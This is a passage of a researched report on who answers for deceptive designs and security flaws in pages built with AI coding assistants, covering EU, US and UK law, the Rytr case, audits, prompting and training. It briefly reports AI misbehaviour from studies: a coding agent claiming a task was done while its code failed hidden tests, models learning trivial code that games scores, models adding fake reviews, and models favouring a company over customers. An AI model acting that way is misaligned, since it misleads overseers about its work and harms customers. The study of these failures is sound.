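A coding assistant adds one more party to blame. The manager can blame the developer, who can blame the model. Krauß and colleagues call this "moral outsourcing" and warn that it can leave nobody clearly accountable. Making the company that releases the code answer to its customers avoids the problem, because customers don't need to find out who wrote which line.

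The company can still hold its developers to account for what they control. Suppose a developer notices that the window has no close button and tells the manager, who orders the release anyway. The manager made that decision, and the company should answer for it. But a developer who never opened the page has failed at part of the job. The difference is clearer with security flaws, since a manager can try to close a window but may be unable to spot a missing access rule. A written record of what the developer reported would help separate these cases.

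Being told to do something isn't a complete excuse, however. A developer who knowingly publishes invented reviews at a manager's request still takes part in deceiving customers. But the developer usually gains much less from the deception than the company does, and has less power to stop it.

### When the owner can't check the code

Many people who use app builders can't read code, and Chen and colleagues note that users often trust a model's output without careful review. The kernel developers require contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit, and tell those who can't, "do not submit the resulting changes."

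This is less harsh than it sounds for the shop owner, who can open the page on a phone, put shoes in the cart and try to leave the membership window without reading any code. They can also ask someone else to check the parts they don't understand, as they might hire an electrician before opening a physical shop. Or they can start with a simpler page that lists the shoes and opening hours and collects no customer data. LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, similarly advises newcomers to start with small contributions that they fully understand.

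The advice not to publish what you can't check works less well when owners don't realise they can't check something. For example, an owner who logs in successfully may not suspect that the page never checks the password. The advice would stop this owner only if the app builder, or someone else, had explained that access to customer data needs a separate test.

Review can also take longer than generating the code, which seems to defeat the purpose of the assistant. LLVM's developers describe this as a shift of effort "from the implementor to the reviewer". They call a contribution "extractive" when the effort of reviewing and accepting it outweighs its benefit to the project, and they require contributors to read all AI-written material before asking anyone else to review it. Similarly, if the shop owner saves an hour by not testing the page, customers will find the faults instead. But an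 owner whose competitors skip the test may feel pressure to skip it too.

A more serious objection is that the blame may fall on the person with the least control. The shop owner didn't train the model, write its system prompt or choose the database's starting settings. If the same model leaves the close button off 10,000 pages, holding each owner responsible relies on 10,000 people to notice the same fault separately. Supporters can reply that owners who are held responsible for faults will move to better tools, which gives toolmakers a reason to improve. But this only works if owners know which tool caused the fault and whether it happens to other people.

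A contributor is responsible for a change whether or not it is labeled as AI-written, but the label helps others see that the same model keeps making the same mistake. LPAR objects that without the kernel's tags, nobody will readily know whether AI-written code introduced a defect. The Vibe Security Radar relies on this kind of trace, so dropping the tags will probably make some AI-written flaws harder for it to find. Holding the releasing company responsible gives customers someone to turn to, but it won't reveal a fault that thousands of companies share unless somebody also tracks where the code came from.

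## The case for legal duties and outside audits

A customer stuck behind the shop's membership window can do little except leave. They can't see the code, and they don't know which model wrote it or whether thousands of other shops have the same window. Supporters of public rules argue that customers need legal protection because every company involved can decide that the problem is someone else's responsibility. They want legal duties for the companies that make and release software, and outside auditors to test the coding tools.

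### Why companies may leave the problem to each other

Checking costs money, so each company gains if another one does it. The model developer can point to its usage policy, the app builder to its contract and the shop owner to the tool. A company that checks voluntarily takes on a cost that its competitors avoid.

Competition makes this worse when a harmful design is profitable. Suppose two online shoe shops use the same pop-up with no close button, and in each shop it pushes 100 customers a month into a €5 membership they didn't want. A shop that adds a close button gives up €500 a month, while its rival still has that income to spend on advertising. A law that binds both shops lets an honest owner fix the page without falling behind the other.

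Customers sometimes punish deception, but they can't punish a leak they never hear about. Lin argues that deceptive patterns erode trust in a brand, which may well matter to a shop that depends on regular customers. Lin also argues that tools with safe defaults could save companies much of the cost of checking that they comply with the law, but those savings depend on such a law existing.

The harm may be large. The European Commission estimates that its latest consumer proposals could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time (reported in Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). That figure covers many practices, from subscriptions to video games, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, and nobody knows how much of it comes from AI-generated pages.

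### Europe's rules on deceptive design

The broadest European rule now in force is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It bans businesses from misleading consumers, pressuring them or otherwise distorting their decisions, and it covers a one-person shoe shop as well as a multinational. A business can break the rule without intending to, and the European Commission's 2021 guidance confirms that this applies to dark patterns. A shop owner therefore can't defend a false countdown by saying that the AI added it.

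The directive includes a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, such as fake consumer reviews and false claims that an offer is about to end. A missing close button isn't on the list, so a regulator acting against the membership window would have to show that the window was likely to change what an average customer did.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is more specific. Since February 2024, it has banned online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. Krauß and colleagues, who use the Act's definition of deceptive design, note that a company can break the rule unknowingly, for example by copying an existing design. But the rule covers platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, so it doesn't apply to a shop that sells only its own shoes. It also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers.

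On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would close this gap. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would repeal the 2005 directive and move its substance into a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country. Article 10 would ban any business with an online interface from designing or running it in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Because of the word "likely", a regulator could act against the membership window without proving that it had tricked anyone.

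The proposal also includes a new blacklist of interface designs. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) mentions fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. The ban would also cover false claims that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026).

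The Commission could add designs to this list without a new law, which would be useful if models start producing new kinds of deception. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops.

It is less clear whether Article 10 would apply to an app builder. The word "designing" seems to fit a company whose tool generates the page. But the proposal governs how businesses treat consumers, and the app builder's customer is another business, the shop. The more natural reading is that only the shop would be responsible for the page.

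None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the EU's national governments still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the final version enters into force. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, also complains that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users.

### American and British rules

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. To call a practice unfair, the FTC has to show that the practice is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh the injury.

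This test fits the shop's leaking database better than its membership window. Customers can't avoid a leak they don't know about, and no honest person benefits from it. A customer who sees the membership window can at least buy shoes elsewhere. A false countdown is an easier case because the FTC can call it deceptive.

The best-known American case on deceptive design also concerned a membership. The FTC accused Amazon of violating Section 5 and a law on online subscriptions by signing people up for Prime without their clear consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to give customers a clear button for declining Prime, similar to what the shoe shop's customers need.

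But the FTC alleged that people at Amazon knew about the problem and resisted fixing it. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the agency would treat an owner who never noticed that a button was missing.

Under the regulations for the California Consumer Privacy Act, an interface can be a dark pattern because of its effect, and the company's intent is only one factor. A company can also be at fault if it learns of such an interface and doesn't fix it. However, the rules concern choices about personal data, such as agreeing to its sale, and they apply mainly to companies with large revenues or a lot of data. A small shoe shop would usually fall below those thresholds.

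Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 is more relevant to toolmakers. Its rules on unfair practices took effect in April 2025, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. The Act bans fake reviews and also bans offering businesses a service that facilitates them. A company that sells a tool for writing fake reviews would seem to break that second rule. It is less clear whether the maker of a general coding assistant would break it if the assistant added fake reviews to a shop page it was asked to improve.

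| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Does a breach require intent? | Does it reach the toolmaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | No | Mainly for how it treats its own consumers |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force for online platforms | No | Only if it runs such a platform |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal | No | Unclear, probably not for a shop's page |
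| US FTC Act, Section 5 | In force | No | Sometimes, if it supplies the means to deceive |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | In force | No, but intent counts as a factor | Mainly for its own handling of personal data |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | In force | Generally no | Yes, if it offers a service that facilitates fake reviews |

Under most of these laws, the owner's good intentions are no defence. The toolmaker's liability depends on how directly it contributed to the deception, an issue the FTC had to consider in a case about an AI writing tool.

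### The Rytr case

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that could write customer reviews, among many other things. The FTC brought a case against the company in September 2024. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency alleged that the tool produced detailed reviews containing specific claims unrelated to what the user had typed. Subscribers could generate unlimited reviews, and some had generated thousands.

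Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC banned it from offering any service for generating reviews. The FTC set the ban aside a year later, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (22 December 2025).

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive, and it rejects the case against Rytr under each. Applying the same three to a coding assistant gives mixed results.

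- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material. The FTC found no allegation that Rytr had created such material itself, only that its customers might have used the tool to do so. The shoe shop study offers a somewhat stronger case, because its participants asked for more sales and ChatGPT came up with the fake reviews.
- The product is deceptive by its nature. The FTC rejected this for Rytr because people could use the tool honestly, for instance to draft a review and then edit it. A coding assistant has even more honest uses.
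- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC pointed out that the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew its reviews were used illegally, or even that anyone had published them.

The third argument applies more strongly to an app builder than to a model developer. A builder that hosts the shop can see that the invented reviews are online, while the developer may never learn what happened to the code. A public audit could also make it harder for a company to claim ignorance, although evidence that a tool often invents reviews might not prove that its maker knew about a particular shop.

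The FTC also rejected the claim that Rytr's service was unfair, because the complaint showed no likely injury and ignored the tool's benefits. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had argued when the case began that the same reasoning would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors. This is a good defense of a tool that writes what its user asks for, but a much weaker one of a coding assistant, which can add fake reviews to a page when its user asks only for more sales.

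Lawyers have read the reversal as a retreat from pursuing toolmakers. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) describes it as a limit on cases that rely mainly on speculation about how customers might misuse a product. According to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026), the FTC is now focusing on people who publish fake reviews. The agency has written to companies to remind them of its 2024 rule against such reviews.

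For now, an American shop owner who publishes invented reviews faces more legal risk than the company whose model wrote them. That could change again. Ferguson had voted against the original order, and the FTC justified setting it aside partly by citing President Trump's policy of removing burdens on AI. But the agency left all three routes to liability open, so a later case with better evidence of what the toolmaker knew might succeed.

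### Who pays for unsafe software

The law on unsafe software is newer and reaches further up the supply chain. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including phone apps and computer programs. The Act's first duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of digital products must now report any flaw in their products that attackers are already exploiting. They must give an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). They must also submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The Act's main requirements, which include secure default settings, apply from 11 December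 2027.

The Act would do little for customers of the shop's website, because it generally excludes websites that don't support the functions of another digital product. If the owner also released a shopping app for phones, the Act would probably cover it, so the same missing password check could violate the Act in the app but not on the website. A company that sells a coding program must make that program secure, but this duty doesn't by itself require the company to secure everything its customers build with it.

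The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and it counts software as a product. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, customers there may have to wait to use these rules, since a directive normally can't bind private companies without a national law. The 1985 rules still apply to products that went on the market before the deadline.

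The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents, saying that a company that sells one under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

The shop's customers would therefore get very little from the directive. Someone who paid for an unwanted membership has lost only money, and a leaked address is a breach of privacy. The customer whose address leaked may have a claim under EU data protection law, but usually against the shop, which decided to collect the address. A customer would have a better claim under the directive if a faulty app wiped the photos from their phone.

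Where the directive does apply, the toolmaker could be liable. An injured person can claim from the maker of a defective component as well as from the company that built it into a product. Software developers, including providers of AI systems, count as manufacturers. But the directive treats "the mere source code of software" as information, not a product. The provider of a chatbot that outputs a page of code might therefore avoid liability, while the provider of an app builder that delivers a running application looks much more like a manufacturer. Courts will have to decide which tools the directive covers.

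Several of its other rules would help customers against an app builder:

- A warning can't make a defective product safe, so an app builder couldn't avoid liability just by listing everything that might go wrong.
- A manufacturer stays liable even if the damage also required an attacker to exploit the flaw.
- When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect if the customer shows that one is likely. The customer doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

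The European Parliament and Council also allow a court to treat a product as defective because it comes from the same production series as one already proven defective. This rule probably doesn't apply to every page from one model, because the pages vary from one run to the next, but it would be powerful if it did.

The Commission had planned a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to an AI product. By October 2026, lawmakers were arguing over whether to bring such rules back. A Green member said of the matter, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability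 rules*).

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. This applies to the model developer, the app builder and the shop. But the law gives customers no new right to compensation. They still have to show that the company is liable on other grounds, and the company can still argue that someone else was partly at fault.

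Two proposals in the US Congress would go further. One bill, summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, would apply product liability to AI systems, so that people could sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. That wording fits an AI agent that breaks into someone's website better than a model that leaves out a close button, so the draft might not help the shop's customers.

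### What an outside audit could add

A regulator who receives a complaint about a shoe shop's website sees one faulty page. To find out whether the fault comes from the AI tool that wrote the page, someone has to give the tool many requests and count how often the fault appears. Toolmakers can do this themselves, but they have little reason to publish poor results, and each would probably choose a test on which it did well. An outside auditor can give every tool the same test.

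Lin's proposed audit, for example, would collect 600 designs, with 50 from each tool under each of four kinds of request. Neutral requests would be simply for a page, business requests for a page that keeps customers subscribed, and creative requests for something experimental. The fourth kind would be explicitly for a manipulative page, such as a cancellation process that is as difficult as possible.

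A program would first search the designs for warning signs, including faint text, an "Accept" button much larger than "Decline", and phrases like "offer expires". People would then review the flagged designs, confirm each deceptive pattern and judge how bad it was.

This saves work, but the reviewers would never see a design that the program passed. The program could easily miss a membership window without a close button, because the window needn't have faint text, mismatched buttons or suspicious words. An auditor could reduce this problem by also having people check a random sample of the designs that the program passed.

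The plan then adds up a score, which Lin calls the Deception Severity Index. Safe designs score 0, mild patterns 1, serious patterns 3 and critical patterns 5. The auditor multiplies the number of patterns at each level by its points and adds the results. Two very different tools can get the same total:

| Tool | Mild patterns (1 point) | Serious patterns (3 points) | Critical patterns (5 points) | Score |
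|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 2 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

Tool A mostly nags customers, but twice it does something like adding an item to their cart unasked. Tool B never does that, but ten times it forces customers to register or hides the terms from them. A shop owner choosing between the tools would want to know this but couldn't tell from the scores, since both tools score 30. The ranking also depends on how many points each kind of pattern is given. If a critical pattern counted for 10 points instead of 5, tool A would score 40 and tool B would still score 30.

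An auditor could avoid the problem by publishing the number of harmful patterns at each level of severity. A regulator might then set a strict limit on critical patterns, such as stealing from customers, and a looser one on mild patterns, such as nagging, so that a reduction in mild patterns couldn't make up for critical ones.

The four kinds of request also need separate scores, because a tool that obeys a request for a manipulative page has a different fault from one that produces such a page unasked. Only the second fault would affect a shop owner who had no intention of manipulating customers. Comparing types of tool is also difficult, because an audit of 600 designs, with 50 for each of the four kinds of request, can cover only three tools. If each type has one tool, auditors can't tell whether a bad result comes from the type or from that particular tool.

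Lin reports no results, so the plan shows how an audit could work but not which tools would pass.

Anyone with an account can test a tool from outside, but only a law can make toolmakers open their records or act on the findings. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a 2026 discussion draft in the US Congress that would provide for independent verification organisations for the most advanced AI models. Neither was designed for the pages that coding tools produce. An auditor may hesitate to fail the company that hired it, so a public body should probably choose the auditor even if the toolmaker pays.

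### Cost, vague wording and slow enforcement

A legal duty that Amazon can manage could be too much for a small shop. The Digital Services Act therefore exempts small platforms from its rule on deceptive interfaces, and the Cyber Resilience Act spares small manufacturers from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. But the proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover every business with an online interface, and according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 12 months is a short time for so many businesses to redesign their pages.

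Exempting small shops saves them money but leaves their customers unprotected, and small shops are the most likely to publish a page without review. Placing part of the duty on app builders would avoid this. One app builder could then pay for a test of pop-up windows that protects the customers of 10,000 shops, and the shop owners might pay slightly more for their subscriptions. Small app builders would need some relief too, perhaps through duties that grow with the number of sites they publish.

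Critics can also fairly complain that terms like "manipulate" are vague. The annotators in Chen and colleagues' audit counted brightly coloured buttons as deceptive, and a regulator who agreed with them would find fault with a huge number of ordinary shops. Shop owners need to know in advance what the law forbids. A blacklist gives them that certainty for fake reviews and false countdowns, but a company can get around it with a design that isn't listed.

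The proposed Digital Fairness Act is meant to solve this by combining a blacklist with a general ban. It would work best if regulators relied on the blacklist for small shops and kept the general ban for companies with their own lawyers and designers. An app builder could check for most of the blacklisted designs automatically, though the owner would still need to confirm facts such as when a sale ends.

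Slow enforcement is harder to fix. The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 and settled more than two years later, and by then coding tools had gone through several generations of models. The order against Rytr took less time but lasted only about a year. If a regulator needs two years to deal with a faulty model, the developer may retire it before the case ends, while the pages it generated are still online.

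A law can still change behaviour before anyone goes to court. Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for violations that affect consumers across much of the EU, which is enough to matter to any large company. The threat means much less to a small online shop, because no regulator has the staff to check them all. But a regulator could test the main app builders each year, because there are few of them.

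## Whether instructions and training reduce harmful output

People disagree about who should check AI-generated pages partly because they disagree about how much a model's defaults can improve. Suppose a model leaves the close button off 10,000 sign-up windows. If better instructions or training prevented 90% of those faults, 1,000 would be left for app builders, shop owners and regulators to catch. If they prevented 30%, 7,000 would remain, and later checks would matter nearly as much as before.

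There is little evidence on deceptive design, and so far it looks more like the second case. Researchers have done many more experiments on security, where reminders help a little and training looks more promising.

### Instructions for shop pages

One version of Chen and colleagues' system prompt had nine business rules, such as "Maximize sales and revenue." These raised the share of components with a deceptive design from 52.5% to 68.3%, a statistically significant change, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Another version, with seven usability rules, lowered the share to 46.7%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

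The business rules mostly changed how the components looked. Of the 210 instances of deceptive design they added, 175 were interface interference, 31 were social engineering, and only about four were forced action, sneaking or obstruction. So a shop owner who never mentions sales may get a less pushy page, but is probably about as likely to get a window that traps customers.

The team ran a second study to look for instructions that worked better. It used two of the four models and six of the 15 components, chosen to cover high, middling and low rates of deception. Each model made each component six times under each set of rules, giving 72 components per set. The last two columns below show how many of each model's 36 components had a deceptive design.

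| Rules in the system prompt | Example | Share with a deceptive design | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.2% | 22 | 17 |
| Usability | "Have high visibility of functions." | 56.9% | 19 | 22 |
| Avoid deception | "avoid any deceptive or manipulative design patterns" | 48.6% | 17 | 18 |
| Definition of deception | Don't make "an interaction more difficult than it inherently needs to be" | 45.8% | 16 | 17 |
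| Twelve human values | "Help users feel calm and in control." | 38.9% | 11 | 17 |

The human-values prompt did best, but the overall difference between the five conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). If all five worked equally well, differences at least this large would occur about one time in five. The study was too small to rule out a real benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 54% to 39%, a study would need roughly 170 components per condition, more than twice as many as this one had.

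All of the improvement from the human-values prompt came from Gemini, whose count of deceptive components halved. DeepSeek-V3 had 17 both with the prompt and with no special rules. Someone would have to repeat the test before concluding that the prompt works on Gemini, because picking out the better of two models after seeing the results makes a lucky finding more likely.

The annotators used the models' explanations, which could also distort this comparison. A model told to respect customers might stop writing that an orange button "creates urgency" without changing the button. Some changes did appear on the page, though. Chen and colleagues describe a product card with a "View Details" button instead of "Buy Now", which the model linked to informed consent, and calmer colours, which it linked to the rule about feeling in control.

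For the shop owner's sign-up page, the details of the rules probably matter more than how high-minded they sound. One of the twelve values is to disclose what information a page collects and who receives it, which applies directly to the missing privacy notice. None of the twelve mentions a way to close a window. The definition prompt comes closer because it prohibits forcing people to take an extra action before they can continue. Nobody has tested a prompt that requires a close button.

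A tool could also instruct the model after the page exists. In *Don't Detect, Just Correct* (2025), Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues gave GPT-4o the code of a fictional ticket shop that pushed visitors towards VIP tickets, and told it to "Make that less manipulative". After several rounds, it produced a fair page. But this was only one example, and GPT-4o succeeded less than half the time in the study.

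### Security reminders and working code

Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the code still worked, which security researchers can usually test. A model can make code safer by making it do less, as with a sign-up form that never leaks an address because it rejects them all. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) therefore gives code less credit for security if it doesn't work.

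*Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) found that a security-aware prompt cut the vulnerability rate by 37% for the small model Qwen3-4B and by up to 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. The prompt was least reliable when the requested feature conflicted with secure practice, and it worsened up to 19% of those cases.

Newer models still make mistakes after a much more specific reminder. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for secure production code and told them which weaknesses to avoid. The code had a detectable flaw 23% of the time. The team had looked for harmless requests that tend to produce flaws, so the rate for ordinary requests is probably lower.

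Einstein and colleagues then had a program write a better system prompt. The program repeatedly tried a prompt on many coding tasks, ran static analysis on the results, and had a model revise the prompt to address the flaws. The revised prompts cut flaws by up to 48%, and the code passed about as many tests as before. The prompts also helped on 203 requests taken from real coding sessions. However, the same static analysis tool guided the revisions and scored the final results, so some of the gain may come from avoiding patterns that this tool detects.

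Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-generated code and retested many of the methods. Security methods reduced the number of warnings from code-checking tools far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure. Only 70 of the 628 studies had measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve.

Kadam also compared 66 methods with simply generating several versions and keeping the one that ranked best. With the same computing budget, only one method clearly beat this, which is about as many as chance would produce. An app builder could likewise generate several versions of a sign-up page and keep the best, if it could tell which one that was.

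Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, show how security advice can interfere with working code. They took 186 features from real software projects where a human programmer had once introduced a vulnerability, and asked an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet to build each one again. They then tested separately whether each feature worked and whether it was secure.

| Security advice | Features that worked | Features that worked and were secure |
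|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 (57.0%) | 22 (11.8%) |
| The agent first picks the likely risks from a list | 93 (50.0%) | 27 (14.5%) |
| The prompt names the exact type of risk | 103 (55.4%) | 28 (15.1%) |

Even telling the agent the exact risk produced only six more features that were both working and secure. When the agent had to pick the risks itself, it chose about seven per feature, although each usually had only one, and it often missed the right one. This approach reduced the number of working features by 13.

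*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that, when given extra security information, wrote code so strict that it rejected valid lists of language preferences, such as `en-US, en; q=0.9`. Browsers routinely send lists like this, so a shop using that code might be safe from an attack but fail for ordinary customers. Across four models, the extra information improved security, but the loss of working code largely cancelled the gain.

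Claude 4 Sonnet is now an old model. Kadam tested 13 current models and found that security improves as models become more capable. Even so, the leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about 40% of the tasks in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 45% for the older agent when given the general reminder.

*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models introduced more vulnerabilities as requests became less clear, complete and consistent, and fewer when asked to reason step by step or correct their own work. For whole applications, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* found that the two most helpful measures were asking for a "production-ready" application and running the model inside agent software with extra security protections, though neither eliminated the vulnerabilities. Shop owners can type "production-ready" themselves, but an app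 builder could add it to every request so that they don't need to know the phrase.

### Rules stored with the project

Developers can also write standing rules in a file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding assistant reads before it starts. Few developers use these files for security. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites one study that found security content in 14.8% of 2,303 such files, and another in which about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security.

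Writing more rules may not help much. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a test of a one-page rules file with four coding agents. Three agents' scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. The fourth reported that it had finished the task, and its own tests passed, but its code failed most of the hidden tests. The test covered only one file, and a better one might do more. But a shop owner can't be sure that a page is safe just because the project has a rule about safety.

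### Training for secure code

Training may reduce the trade-off between secure and working code. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that agents that produced insecure code were less likely to plan, write and test for security needs that the request left unstated. It therefore trained a model on examples of agents doing these things, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many tasks and is rewarded for good results.

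On four benchmarks, the trained models completed more tasks with code that was both working and secure. They also improved on types of weakness absent from their training, and their general coding ability did not decline. Showing the model how to plan and test for hidden risks mattered more than adding examples of secure code. When a model almost never succeeded, it learned little from rewards alone and needed detailed hints from a teacher.

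These results suggest that a model can learn to look for what a request leaves out, which the sign-up page also needs. But Kadam gives a reason for caution. In that retest, training methods clearly beat the generate-and-choose approach only on warnings from the analysis tools those methods relied on. The review also describes models that learned to write trivial code because it scored well.

No published experiment appears to have trained a coding model to avoid deceptive design and then counted the deceptive patterns in the pages it wrote. A developer could probably train and test a model this way for missing close buttons, because a program can open a window and try to close it. Testing whether a bright green button is deceptive would be much harder. Training therefore seems most likely to help with the faults that trap customers, which are also among the worst.

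### When the owner asks for more sales

If an app builder's system prompt tells its model to support customers' autonomy, that instruction may work well until a shop owner asks for more sign-ups, for example by writing, "This page isn't getting enough members. Make it convert better."

The model could satisfy both by explaining the membership's benefits clearly and keeping the close button. It could put the app builder's instructions above the owner's and refuse to add any pressure. Or it could add a countdown and justify it on the grounds that a deadline helps customers decide. The last outcome is a real risk because broad values can be interpreted in many ways.

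Nobody appears to have tested this conflict between business and protective instructions on generated pages. Chen and colleagues gave each model either business rules or protective rules, but not both. In the shoe shop study, participants kept asking for more sales, but the researchers added no protective instructions. Lin's proposed audit would include requests for higher sales but no protective prompt.

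The coding experiment closest to this question had mixed results. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a rule, then added code comments with arguments against it. One rule was to anonymize user records, and the objection in the comments was that this made the data less accurate. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always followed the rule. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes broke it, and told the user that it was exporting the records "without anonymization".

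All three models mostly followed rules that favoured security, but they were less likely to follow rules that required something insecure. GPT-5 mini was instructed to skip a repeated login check for speed, and by the ninth of 12 tasks it was ignoring the instruction in every run. A protective rule may therefore hold up well when it matches priorities the model has already learned. It is unknown whether models give as much priority to letting a customer out of a pop-up as to protecting passwords. The pressure in this experiment also came from comments in the code, and a direct request from the owner might have a stronger effect.

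Experiments outside coding show that commercial goals can change a model's behaviour without any instruction to do harm. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, So (2026) ran 3,600 trials in which eight models judged ambiguous signs of a safety violation. Adding a goal of maximising profit made them dismiss the risk 6.8 percentage points more often.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects in customer service chats. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund every time until the airline's system prompt instructed it to promote the voucher. Of the 15 models tested, 14 followed such instructions. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies.

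A chat reply is very different from a web page, but that exception is encouraging because it shows that a capable model needn't pursue every sales goal it receives. The other 14 may also offer some hope for app builders. They obeyed the system prompt at the customer's expense, so an app builder could use its own system prompt to protect customers, and those instructions would take priority over the owner's request for sales.

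### A test that could settle it

The most useful test would give current models both a protective prompt and a realistic sales goal, and have them build whole pages with working JavaScript. The researchers should preregister the test by publishing their main measure and analysis plan before they collect any results, so that they can't choose the model or pattern with the most flattering results afterwards.

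Each model would build the same pages under four conditions: no protective prompt, a general reminder, a prompt about human values, and specific rules such as "every pop-up needs a visible way to close it". Half the requests would be plain, and half would come from an owner who wants more members and keeps asking. The wording of the goal may matter too. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares orders to reach a target with prompts that only make the target attractive. None of its 40 scenarios is about interface design, but researchers could use the same distinction.

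Annotators should use each page as a customer would, without seeing the model's explanation or knowing which prompt produced it. They should count windows that trap people separately from bright buttons, and check that customers can still join and buy shoes. Some pages should come from app builders, whose own prompts and components might change the result.

If 13% of pages had a window that users could not close, as in Chen and colleagues' earlier audit, the test would need more than 300 pages per condition to have a good chance of detecting a drop by half. Testing several app builders and a few models would bring the total into the thousands. Generating that many pages would be cheap, but labelling them by hand would be slow.

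If harmful output fell by nine-tenths and stayed that low even when the owner demanded sales, that would be a strong reason to put most of the effort into defaults. If the benefit disappeared when the owner asked for more members, app builders would need to check the finished page, however good their system prompt was.

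## How well automated checkers recognise harmful patterns

An app builder that wants to check every finished page needs an automated checker, because nobody can inspect thousands of shops by hand. The checker must catch membership windows that trap customers and must avoid delaying honest shops.

The simplest checkers apply fixed rules to the code or the displayed page. Others have an AI model judge the code or a screenshot, or have an AI agent use the site as a customer would. The strongest check is a mathematical proof that the code behaves in a stated way on every input the proof covers.

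### Rules that a program can test

A rule works best when it describes something measurable, like the button sizes Lin would compare. Pandey's program flags a close control that is off the screen or less than 30% opaque. Here are four rules an app builder could use, each with a way a bad page could still pass.

| Rule | How to test it | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
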